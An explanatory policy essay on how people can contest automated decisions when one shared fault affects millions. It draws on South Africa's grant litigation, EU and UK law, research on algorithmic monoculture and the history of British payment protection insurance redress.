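# Contesting automated decisions when one error affects millions of people

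## Errors repeated across millions of decisions

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use computer systems to decide who gets a loan, a policy, a job interview or a benefit. One system may decide millions of cases, so a single fault can wrong many people in the same way, and most of them cannot tell that it has happened. Appeals and complaints, the usual remedies for a bad decision, deal with one person at a time. Financial regulators faced a similar problem long before AI, when firms sold unsuitable products to whole groups of customers.

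South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how many people one automated system can affect. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, at R350 a month, and raised it to R370 (about $23) in April 2024. It goes to working-age adults with almost no income. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and the social security agency approved 8.3 million, according to Twala (2025), the judge who heard a challenge to the scheme in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. People can apply only online. Software matches each applicant against government databases and checks how much money reached the applicant's bank account that month. Commercial banks check these accounts under contract, May (2026) reported in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*.

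The bank check counts every deposit as income, whatever it was for. A one-off gift, or money belonging to a relative who shares the account, can push someone over the monthly limit of R624. Both sides in the case accepted that the databases keep people on the tax, student aid or unemployment insurance lists after they should have come off them. Appeals did little to correct either fault, because the regulations barred appellants from submitting evidence they had not supplied with the application. Twala held both checks unfair and unreasonable.

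The state appealed, and in August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case and reserved judgment. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers' counsel told the court there were a million appeals a month, that 99% of them were unsuccessful, and that wrongful exclusions might be as high as 33%. The 33% figure is uncertain. The High Court judgment records a similar estimate, 35% of eligible claimants, from a 2021 research report that inferred it from the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people move in and out of work. Counsel for the social development department replied that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that its staff could never do the same. This argument is hard to dismiss, so returning the work to clerks is not much of a solution.

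The South African checks use fixed rules and data matching rather than artificial intelligence in the sense of a system that learns from data. In allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues that the same risks carry over to AI. This follows easily, because the harm requires only one procedure applied to a very large number of people. If anything, a learned system makes matters worse. Lawyers could read the South African rule and argue about what "income" meant, but a rule that a model has derived from past cases may be harder for them to read.

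### The terms

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. The *deployer* is the firm or public body that uses the system, as distinct from the company that built it. *Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. For example, a refused grant applicant in South Africa had a right of appeal and ninety days to use it, but very little contestability.

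*Correlated error* means mistakes that occur together across many decisions because they share a cause. *Mis-selling* is the sale of a financial product that was unsuitable, or whose terms or costs the seller misrepresented or hid. *Redress* is anything that remedies a wrong, such as money, a corrected decision or a repaired record. Someone denied a grant because of an outdated database entry may need all three, since back pay is of limited use if the same entry blocks next month's application.

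### Independent and shared errors

Suppose an agency makes five million decisions a year, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, whether or not the others are. The expected number of errors is 5,000,000 × 0.02, or 100,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is √(5,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 313. In roughly 95 years out of 100, the total will fall between 99,400 and 100,600. The agency can therefore predict the number of errors closely enough to staff an appeals office, even though it can't predict which people will be affected.

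Now suppose there are no slips, but each year's software has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100,000 a year, but 98 years out of 100 have none and the other two have five million each. The standard deviation rises to 700,000, more than two thousand times the earlier figure. Someone comparing only the two agencies' long-run error rates would miss this difference.

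Real systems lie between these extremes, but even a slight correlation between errors makes their total much more variable than it would be if they were independent. If *n* is the number of decisions, *p* the chance of error in each and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two of them, the variance of the total (the square of the standard deviation) is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. With five million decisions, a correlation of only 0.01 gives a standard deviation of about 70,000 errors.

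The total number of errors also hides a pattern. The South African bank check goes wrong whenever other people's money passes through an applicant's account, so its errors repeatedly affect the same kind of people. If these people made up 2% of five million applicants, the total would stay at 100,000 errors and look like the work of the tired clerk. The fault would be visible only by looking at who was affected.

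The two sorts of error need different kinds of review. If everyone the first clerk wronged asks for a review, and a second clerk also errs 2% of the time but for unrelated reasons, about 2,000 of the 100,000 mistakes remain. Running faulty software again on the same inputs returns the same answers, so it corrects no mistakes and leaves each person who was refused with two decisions against them.

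An independent reviewer could also correct a shared fault file by file. At half an hour each, five million files would take 2.5 million hours, or more than 1,500 people working full time for a year to find the same error. A sensible reviewer would stop after the first hundred files and ask for a software repair, but a body with authority only over individual files cannot order one.

An independent reviewer also needs independent evidence. South Africa's regulations provide for an "Independent Tribunal" to decide grant appeals. The department's counsel told the appeal court that the tribunal verifies information from the databases. Refused applicants are supposed to get their entries corrected at the source first. If they have not managed to do so, the tribunal will tend to reach the same result because it is checking the same incorrect record.

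Applying elsewhere is another way to get a second look, and its protection also depends on what data and models the decision-makers share. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) expresses this mathematically. If a model trained on a fresh sample of data has a chance *q* of getting a particular person wrong, and *k* firms each train on their own independent sample, the chance that all of them get that person wrong is *q* to the power of *k*. With *q* at one in ten and three firms, that is one in a thousand. If the three firms use the same model, it stays at one in ten, because applying to the second and third firms only repeats the first decision.

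Cohen and colleagues then distinguish two reasons why a model might fail someone. Training usually involves some randomness, and if that caused the failure, retraining on the same data can fix it. Retraining hardly helps if the data are unrepresentative. In their example, a small group of well-qualified people happens to be missing from the shared data, so every model built on those data may reject them. If the group is one person in a thousand and the data cover a thousand people, there is about a 37% chance that nobody from the group is included. With five thousand people, the chance drops below 1%. These results are theorems about simplified classifiers, and they don't measure how often real lenders or employers face this problem.

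Firms can also share mistakes without sharing a model. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers on equally good models that behave differently, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) point to choices developers make out of habit, such as adopting a popular design or its usual settings without checking whether they suit the task. These habits push separately built systems towards the same behaviour. Arbitrary choices, such as the number that seeds the randomness in training, can instead make two equally accurate models produce different decisions about the same applicant. Researchers disagree about how these effects balance out in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions through one supplier's tests were rejected for all ten, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models make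 similar mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), however, doubts that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of being excluded everywhere.

### Mis-selling as the nearest precedent

Large-scale mis-selling has the same structure as the faulty software. A head office designs one product, writes one sales script or sets one commission rule, and thousands of staff apply it to millions of customers. The errors share a cause, even though each sale looks like a private conversation. The best-known British case is payment protection insurance (PPI), which banks sold to millions of people whom it did not suit. City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in ‘two weeks’* puts the cost at £38bn.

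Victims of mis-selling often do not know they have been harmed. A hidden commission does not appear on the paperwork, and an unsuitable policy may look fine until the holder tries to claim. The same is true of automated decisions. Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal*, which draws lessons from the prosecution of British sub-postmasters on the evidence of a Post Office computer system, points out that people cannot contest an automated decision if they do not know an algorithm was involved. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles complaints against British financial firms, reported in February that it had received "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, although about three-quarters of firms were deploying it. This could mean that there was little to complain about, since firms had mostly kept people in the loop, or that customers could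 not see that AI was involved.

The two problems sometimes overlap. Neil Hodge reported in Compliance Week that a British lender used automated decisions to put sales ahead of checking whether customers were a credit risk. The lender avoided a £72.9m penalty because it could not afford to pay it and also reimburse its customers.

But the precedent is imperfect, probably most importantly because automated systems refuse people as well as selling to them. Someone with a mis-sold policy has a contract and payment records, and is on the firm's customer list. A person the firm turned away may have only an email, and the firm has less reason to keep the file. The loss is also harder to calculate, because a firm can refund premiums with interest, but the value of a refused loan depends on what the applicant would have done with it.

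The motives also differ, since mis-selling usually made money for the seller, while a lender that wrongly rejects good borrowers loses their business and so has some reason to look for the fault. Not every deployer has this incentive. Twala concluded that the South African state persisted with its bank check to reduce the number of beneficiaries and the cost.

A sales script can stay the same for years, but a firm may update a model every few weeks, so that two people refused a month apart have dealt with different systems. Unless the deployer keeps a *decision record* (the stored inputs, system version and output needed to check or rerun a past decision), it may be impossible to establish later whom a fault affected. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) is a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. It warns that accountability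 becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely more on outside suppliers. Several firms may also rent the same model from one supplier. Mills expects that a change or failure in a widely used model could then spread quickly through firms and markets, and a supervisor looking at one firm at a time might see only a few odd cases at each.

An unnamed compliance head at a British wealth manager, quoted by City AM, thought that something like PPI "could happen in two weeks with AI". This is a guess, and it comes from a report by a company in the compliance business, but software can plainly process customers faster than a sales force can. That speed also helps with correcting errors, because a deployer that has kept good records can run a corrected system over every old case, which is impossible with conversations held at a bank counter in 1998.

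### Five answers and four questions

Lawmakers and regulators have five main ways of dealing with this kind of error. An individual right to contest lets the person affected demand an explanation, a human review or a new decision. An ombudsman, an independent body, settles individual complaints without a court, usually free for the complainant. A regulator can order firms to review a whole group of past cases and compensate the people they wronged, including those who never complained. A collective action, which Americans call a class action, combines many similar claims in one lawsuit. The law can also require firms to look for their own errors and fix them before anyone asks.

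These approaches can coexist, but money and staff spent on one are not available for another, and the case for each depends on four factual questions. The first is how widely the errors of AI systems are shared. If most are isolated, individual appeals will catch them and the more elaborate remedies are a waste. The second is whether complaints reveal a shared error, because individual rights and ombudsmen both depend on somebody noticing it. The third is how past automated errors were discovered. A duty on firms to find their own faults looks stronger if firms have a record of finding them, and weaker if journalists, courts and the people harmed made the discoveries. The fourth is whether one correction can serve everyone affected. A computer can recalculate five million payments with the right formula, but of two people who lost the same grant for the same reason, one may have lost a month's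 groceries and the other a home.

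## The case for an individual right to contest

Supporters of an individual right to contest defend it on grounds of dignity, accuracy and the rule of law. Some also argue that a single person's challenge can expose a problem in the whole system, which matters most when one fault affects millions.

The first ground is that a decision-maker owes people a hearing as well as a correct result. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay that goes on to criticise individual appeals, gives the example of the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The pandemic stopped its exams in 2020, and the organisation behind it estimated grades for 175,000 students from their coursework, earlier exam sessions and data about their schools. A strong student at a weak school could lose marks because of how earlier students there had done, and students could not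 appeal the predictive part of their grades. For people who hold this view, denying students a hearing is wrong even if the estimate is right.

Hearings also correct mistakes, because the person affected often knows something the file leaves out, such as the fact that last month's deposit belonged to a brother. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, American courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much an extra safeguard would help against what it would cost the government. Eldridge wanted a hearing before his disability benefits stopped, but the Court held that one afterwards was enough.

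The rule-of-law argument is that when a legislature has decided who qualifies for a benefit, officials should not be able to replace its criteria with whatever their software measures. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) sets out recommendations for US government agencies, drawn up after a workshop with officials, technologists and advocates. It gives the example of a programme that pays for treatment in cases of "medical necessity". Software may check for certain signs of necessity, but an appellant must be free to point to other signs it does not check. South Africa's ban on new evidence in grant appeals fails this requirement.

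*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) develops these ideas into a legal theory. American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on checking whole systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They sort existing ways of contesting decisions into four models along two axes. One axis runs from rules, which fix each step in advance, to standards, which leave the details open. The other runs from pure procedure to substantive rights, which establish grounds on which a challenge should succeed.

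US law on disputed credit card charges, one of their case studies, has detailed rules and substantive rights. It defines a billing error, gives the customer 60 days to report one and gives the card issuer at most 90 days to resolve it. The EU's data protection law, another of their cases, is nearly the opposite. It creates a right to "contest" a decision but leaves both the procedure and the grounds open. This difference matters more as the number of cases grows. A company can process a million disputes under fixed rules fairly cheaply, but it may be able to satisfy a vague standard by sending a million form letters.

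Landau and colleagues call contestability a valuable way to discover systemic errors. They advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may mean that a system needs redesign or withdrawal. If someone reads them together, a thousand successful appeals about other people's deposits point to a fault in the bank check itself, even though each appeal alone looks like a single mistake.

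How well this works depends on the kind of error. Landau and colleagues list several, including wrong data about a person, unrepresentative training data and software that misstates the law. An applicant can often spot wrong data about herself. If the training data are at fault, her file may be entirely correct, and she would need to know something about the system or other applicants to see the problem. Partly for this reason, Landau and colleagues also want agencies to notify the public before adopting a system, so that advocates can challenge it before it harms many people.

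### What the law provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When the basis is a law, as is common with public benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require them to include a right to contest.

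The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a firm can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Landau and colleagues describe a loan officer who may lend only to people with credit scores above 580. The officer signs the refusal, but the score has already determined it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on that score.

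In February 2025 the Court ruled that a customer in Austria had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An algorithm had rated her too unreliable for a phone contract, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company responsible for the assessment, had refused to explain it, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, stresses that the explanation must be detailed enough for her to use her other rights, including the right to contest. The Court did not require firms to hand over their formulas. It suggested that they might comply by telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and it left disputes about trade secrets to regulators and courts.

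A successful challenge under Article 22 changes only the decision about the person who brought it. Remedies in litigation generally are similar, usually concerning specific individuals rather than groups, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum. Data protection regulators can order a firm to change how it processes data, and the SCHUFA ruling altered the legal position of everyone with a credit score, but neither such an order nor the ruling automatically reopens past refusals.

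The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a human makes with an AI system's help. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text on its AI Act Service Desk, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, including those for hiring, credit scoring and deciding eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give the same right, and it does not require the deployer to change anything, including the decision about the person who asked.

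BEUC therefore wants the explanation to be the first step towards a complaint to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority has powers over the system as well as individual cases, so if it chooses to use them, a complaint could also help people who never complained.

Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment passed that summer left that general date unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records, but postponed the requirements for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), also delays the section that classifies those systems as high-risk. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has no practical effect until December 2027. An applicant could argue that it applies sooner because Annex III already lists the systems, but relying on that argument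 would be risky.

Many systems will fall outside the Act even after the postponed rules begin. Under the text from the Council of the EU, a high-risk system already in use by then is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Operators of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender with an old scoring model has no such deadline.

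Britain inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records. If a significant decision has no meaningful human involvement, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also cover decisions authorised by legislation, so in this respect the British right is broader than the European one. Ministers can make further regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

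The British safeguards, like the European ones, concern only the person who objects. If a lender discovers during one customer's appeal that its software misreads income from part-time work, then under these provisions on contesting alone, it may correct that customer's decision and wait for the next person to complain.

### Explanations and evidence

A loan applicant may learn that a lender refused her because of a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She understands the decision, but she can't check how the lender calculated the ratio, find out whether removing a disputed debt would change the decision, or see how the lender treated similar applicants. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) uses this example to argue that people need a right to evidence, and that scholars of algorithmic accountability have confused explaining a decision with being able to contest it.

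Missing evidence is one of five obstacles that Stewart identifies. A person may also receive no reason, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win and find that nobody corrects the record. Most regulation deals with the lack of reasons. A refused grant applicant in South Africa could receive a reason and still lose at the next obstacle.

To see how strongly evidence affects the outcome of a challenge, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged an algorithm's part in a decision. The cases covered employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart coded each case by how much evidence the challengers had obtained. Full access meant they had the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, while partial access meant they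 had outputs or patterns visible in aggregate data. A win was a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

Of the 120 finished cases, challengers with full or partial access won 101 out of 109, or 93%. Those without access won one out of 11, a California case in which public outcry rather than evidence reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

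The quality of the explanation made almost no difference to whether challengers won. Among those with evidence, between 92% and 94% won whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

As Stewart acknowledges, these numbers do not show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers tend to avoid cases they cannot prove, and judges may grant access to evidence in cases that already look strong. The way Stewart selected cases also produced part of the 93%. The sample included regulators' actions that had ended in consent decrees, formal findings or settlements above $50,000. Most of these are wins by the study's definition, and government agencies had evidence in every finished case.

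The coding is another difficulty. One person did all of it, and in borderline cases counted access as partial if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is close to saying that they had a good case. The comparison most relevant to explanations rests on only four failures. The loan applicant's predicament supports the argument better than the statistics do, because an explanation is the deployer's own account and gives the applicant no means of checking it.

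Access to other people's results is particularly useful when an error is shared. In one of the study's cases, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software rejected older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and was offered an interview. The settlement covered more than 200 people. The case is close to Landau and colleagues' ideal, although it depended on a suspicious applicant and a public agency with the power to sue.

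Stewart proposes a right to run that experiment. Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of the application to the same version of the model and see how the scores changed. In a worked example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. Changing only the graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though it would not automatically lose.

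The applicant would see how the system behaves but not its code, which answers much of the objection about trade secrets. She would also choose which details to vary, whereas under the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, the firm can make that choice and leave out the graduation year. Firms might still cheat by making the system behave better during tests, as carmakers did with emissions, so Stewart also proposes surprise audits and penalties.

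Both this proposal and ordinary appeals depend on a record of the decision. Landau and colleagues say that a contestable system must be able to reproduce its original decision from the same inputs, which requires careful version control. Stewart would make deployers keep logs for three years and count missing evidence against them. Without these records, a firm that updates its model every month could answer a challenge by testing a version that never handled the application.

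### Who appeals

The Psyche essay objects that the people who appeal are not representative of the people wronged. Appeals take time, confidence and often money, so better-off people are likely to make more of them, whether or not the machine erred. Suppose software wrongly refuses 10,000 people, half of them well off and half poor. If 40% of the well-off and 5% of the poor appeal, and every appeal succeeds, 3,000 errors remain among the well-off and 4,750 among the poor, whose share of the errors rises from 50% to 61%.

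Nobody in this example is worse off than before, so the objection is weaker for benefits that go to everyone who qualifies than for scarce goods that people compete for, where it is much stronger. If one university applicant wins a higher grade on appeal, another may lose a place. The Psyche essay adds that wealthy parents may persuade reviewers to raise grades that were correct, which would increase the total number of errors. Appeals also rarely correct inflated grades, because hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour. Once the most persistent people have their corrections, the deployer may feel less pressure to fix the software.

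The essay also questions whether human reviewers make decisions more accurate. It cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. This is a serious problem when a reviewer looks at the same file and simply disagrees, but less so when the appellant brings new facts. Meehl himself allowed that someone should override a formula on learning a decisive fact it had missed, such as that the man it predicted would go to the cinema had just broken his leg. In the essay's own figures from Michigan's unemployment system, staff working with the software made false fraud findings about 44% of the time, compared with about 85% for the software alone, which is hardly evidence that people made matters worse.

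The Psyche essay argues instead for a right to have a well-calibrated system make the decision. A mandatory audit or an ombudsman would enforce this right by examining the overall error rate, who is affected by the errors, and whether the designers could have done better with available technology. This would cover people who never appeal, and it seems better than individual appeals for finding a fault that affects many decisions.

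Defenders of individual rights mostly accept that access is unequal and try to make contesting easier. Landau and colleagues note that low-income people struggle to challenge benefit cuts even without advanced technology, because of paperwork, lost working time and the shortage of free lawyers. They call for simpler appeals and for notices that state what people would need to prove. Stewart proposes publicly funded testing services and trained helpers in libraries and job centres. For important decisions, such as those about credit and housing, a standard set of tests would run as soon as the person asked and produce a report in plain language. At a minimum, the person would need to do about as much as when ordering a free credit report.

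Disclosure helps with inequality too. If the deployer must hand over the inputs, the outputs and comparable cases, success depends less on the appellant's ability to guess what went wrong. Landau and colleagues would also stop government contractors from using trade secrecy to frustrate a challenge. A professional adviser who handles forty grant refusals in a month may also recognise a pattern that none of the applicants could see.

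This reply has limits. Stewart concedes that most people may need professional help to contest effectively, and defends the scheme's cost partly on the grounds that few will use it, since only about 4% of Americans with active credit dispute their credit reports each year. But if the right is affordable because few people exercise it, most of those wronged by a shared error will still go without a correction. Audits have a different limit. An applicant who learns that a system disadvantages some group by 3% still doesn't know whether her own refusal was wrong, and the finding gives her no way to reverse it.

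## The case for an ombudsman, tested on payment protection insurance

An ombudsman can reverse the decision in one person's case and also see thousands of similar files, while a lone appellant or an auditor can rarely do both. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has tried this on a very large scale. Parliament gave it its powers in 2000, and little more than a decade later it was receiving hundreds of thousands of complaints about payment protection insurance (PPI). The episode shows how a system built for single complaints copes when many complaints have the same cause.

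### From the firm to the ombudsman

A customer must first complain to the firm, which usually has eight weeks to give a final answer. If she disagrees with the answer, or the firm misses the deadline, she can go to the ombudsman, normally within six months of the final answer. She must also complain within six years of the event or three years of when she knew or should have known that she had grounds, whichever is later. The three-year rule matters most for a hidden error, because the three years do not start until she could have found out about it.

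A caseworker gathers evidence from both sides and suggests an outcome, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The legal test is what the ombudsman considers "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case", according to the UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026). Ombudsmen take account of the law, the regulator's rules and good industry practice, but they do not have to decide as a court would. The decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue. Neither side can appeal, although a court can review whether the ombudsman acted lawfully.

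Customers pay the ombudsman nothing, even if they lose. Firms pay a general levy plus fees for individual cases. Thomas (2016), in *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service*, an independent review for the ombudsman's board, describes how PPI changed these fees. From April 2012 to April 2014 each PPI complaint cost the firm an extra £350, payable when the case opened, so the firms that caused the work paid for the new staff. From 2013 every firm had 25 free cases, which left only about 1% of firms paying case fees, and the largest banks moved to quarterly payments based on forecasts. A fee for each case gives a firm some reason to settle before a customer reaches the ombudsman, but payments based on a forecast weaken that reason, at least until the next forecast.

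Each decision formally settles one complaint, but it can affect others because FCA guidance lists similarity to other complaints and past ombudsman decisions among the factors for firms to consider when they assess complaints. If an ombudsman finds that a bank's telephone script hid the cost of a policy, the bank should apply that finding to other complainants who heard the same script. Firms call this guidance the "read-across rules". One banker told Thomas that, in practice, the bank and the ombudsman could agree on a sample of similar cases, and if the ombudsman upheld the lead case, the bank would take back the rest and settle them. This is the closest the system comes to correcting a shared error in one go, but it starts from complaints, so someone who has not complained may hear nothing.

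### How lenders sold PPI

PPI covered a borrower's repayments after illness, redundancy or some other loss of income. It suited some people. According to Thomas, lenders sold at least 45 million policies, and possibly 60 million, between 1990 and 2010. Banks, car finance companies, furniture shops and store card providers all sold it. Some employees earned six times as much commission on a loan with PPI as on one without. Some customers were told they had to buy it to get the loan, and many did not know they had bought it.

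The most expensive version was the single-premium policy, in which the lender added the whole cost to the loan at the start and charged interest on it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, investigated these sales in 2008. That October, the government news service Wired-Gov reported that firms had told very few customers about the added cost and the interest, and that only half of customers said anyone had told them about the main exclusions. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *ombudsman news* (2008) described a borrower who understood that he was buying insurance but said nobody had told him it was optional. The same issue reported that PPI cases raised very few new questions, but that the policy, the firm's sales practices and the customer's circumstances could each change the result.

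### Fourteen years from warning to redress

The first warnings came from an ombudsman. The Insurance Ombudsman Bureau, a predecessor of the Financial Ombudsman Service, received 446 complaints about PPI and reported in its 1997 annual review that policies contained exclusions customers had not known about. The consumer magazine *Which?* made the same point in September 1998. In April 2001 the new Financial Ombudsman Service warned that firms were not always checking carefully enough whether policies suited the people buying them.

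The FSA did not regulate general insurance sales until January 2005. That September, the charity Citizens Advice published a report on PPI and made a super-complaint, a formal complaint about a whole market, which led the Office of Fair Trading to investigate. The FSA found poor selling in November and later took action against 24 firms. This action came late, since Thomas dates two-thirds of all PPI sales to 2005 or earlier. Lenders still kept selling large numbers of policies, and the FSA did not ask them to stop selling single-premium PPI until May 2009.

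Meanwhile, the ombudsman's new PPI cases rose from 1,832 in the year to March 2007 to 10,675 in the next. In June 2008 PPI made up a quarter of new cases, and the ombudsman was upholding many of them. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Minutes of the ninety fourth meeting of the directors* (2008) record that the board concluded individual complaints were "not the most appropriate way" to deal with what looked like a systemic problem. The board resolved to ask the FSA to consider acting on the whole market. The next month's minutes (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2008) confirm that the chairman had written, and that between 2,000 and 2,500 PPI cases were arriving each month.

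Thomas says the attempt to avoid a complaint-led approach "came to nothing". The FSA did turn to how firms handled complaints. Informa Insurance News 24's *UK's FSA calls for review of PPI sales* reported that the FSA would ask firms to review about 185,000 complaints they had rejected. In August 2010 the FSA published standards for assessing PPI complaints and calculating compensation. The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, challenged the FSA's and the ombudsman's approach in court, arguing that they were imposing new standards on old sales.

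While the case was pending, the ombudsman could not work on most PPI complaints, and its backlog doubled to more than 110,000 between February and June 2011. The High Court ruled against the banks in April 2011, and they dropped the challenge in May. Complaints to firms rose from about 50,000 a month before the ruling to about 150,000 right after it and more than 600,000 in May 2012.

Mass redress came 14 years after the first warning, counting from the 1997 review to the end of the court case. It came ten years after the ombudsman's own first warning and three years after its letter to the FSA. A few hundred complaints had been enough to expose one fault in the product, the hidden exclusions, though in 1997 nobody had described the full range of bad selling. An ombudsman could therefore notice the problem fairly early, but it had no power to stop the sales or make lenders reopen their files,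 so a better system for analysing complaints would not by itself have prevented the delay.

### Handling a million cases

New cases at the ombudsman peaked at almost 400,000 in the year to March 2014, and the service expanded to nearly 4,000 staff. In early 2012, a team of 15 had built a decision-support tool, Navigator, in six weeks. A caseworker entered facts about the policy, the sale and the customer, and Navigator suggested an answer based on how the ombudsman had decided earlier cases. The caseworker could accept, change or reject it. Thomas considers the tool essential to handling so many complaints consistently. But a mistake in the tool could affect thousands of cases, so it was important that caseworkers could reject its suggestions.

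Thomas also asked whether the ombudsman could have decided large groups of cases together, and concluded that wholesale grouping was not viable. Customers had different policies, jobs, health and memories of the sale. Compensation was also complicated. For a credit card, the firm had to work out what the balance would have been without the premiums and the interest on them, refund the difference, and usually add 8% simple interest for any period when the reconstructed account would have been in credit. Disputes about these calculations led to just over 45,000 further complaints between 2011 and the review.

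The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) that the ombudsman had received 1.49 million PPI complaints by January 2016. The ombudsman upheld 89% of those it closed in 2009, and still 62% in 2014–15. If firms had been applying earlier decisions to similar complaints as the guidance intended, they should have settled most of the good claims themselves, and the uphold rate should have fallen much further. Thomas warns that a firm settling many cases in bulk can push the rate up, so it doesn't measure bad handling alone. But the National Audit Office also judged banks' complaint handling poor overall, and the FCA fined Lloyds Banking Group £117m for poor complaint handling. Expecting firms to apply earlier decisions was not enough when they could save money by rejecting people and waiting to see who persisted.

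### Plevin and the deadline

In November 2014 the Supreme Court gave borrowers another ground for compensation. It held that a lender's relationship with its customer, Mrs Plevin, was unfair because the lender had not told her that about 72% of her PPI premium was commission. The FCA later made rules for these claims, which generally treated undisclosed commission of more than half the premium as unfair.

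A hidden commission is more like a software fault than a bad sales conversation is, because the lender can look up the rate without asking the customer anything. According to the FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* (2018), firms identified 1.3 million people whose mis-selling complaints they had rejected but who could now complain about commission, and wrote to tell them. These people still had to complain again to get any money. Firms did not have to write to customers who had never complained, although the same commission rates applied to them. Thomas's doubts about grouping cases are convincing for disputes over what a salesperson said, but much less so for hidden commission.

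The FCA set 29 August 2019 as the deadline for PPI complaints and publicised it in a two-year campaign, for which eighteen firms paid £42.2m. People made 3.7 million complaints in the campaign's first ten months and, according to the FCA's announcement of its final report, 8.9 million in the last fourteen. The monthly average rose from about 370,000 to 636,000, with 1.4 million complaints in August 2019 alone.

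Altogether, people made more than 32.4 million PPI complaints to firms, which had paid over £38bn by the time of that announcement. Firms paid redress in more than 80% of complaints where the person had held a policy. Nearly 40% of all complaints came during the two years of the campaign, long after most of the sales. The Plevin claims account for some of these, but the timing suggests that advertising and a deadline did more to bring people forward than the harm itself had.

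### Claims firms and the people who never claimed

Claims management companies found many of the customers whom banks had not contacted. These companies pursue compensation on a customer's behalf in return for a share of it, typically about 25% and sometimes as much as 40%. Thomas calls them by far the biggest cause of the high number of complaints. About 80% of the PPI cases at the ombudsman came through them, though customers could use the ombudsman for free.

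The National Audit Office estimated that claims management companies took between £3.8bn and £5bn, or roughly 17% to 23%, of the £22.2bn that firms paid out between April 2011 and November 2015. The companies' regulator put their revenue lower, at £2.17bn from all financial claims over six years, so the true amount is uncertain. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the companies' earnings "a failure of the system of regulation and redress", as reported in Wired-Gov's *Action needed now to protect taxpayers from further mis-selling* (2016).

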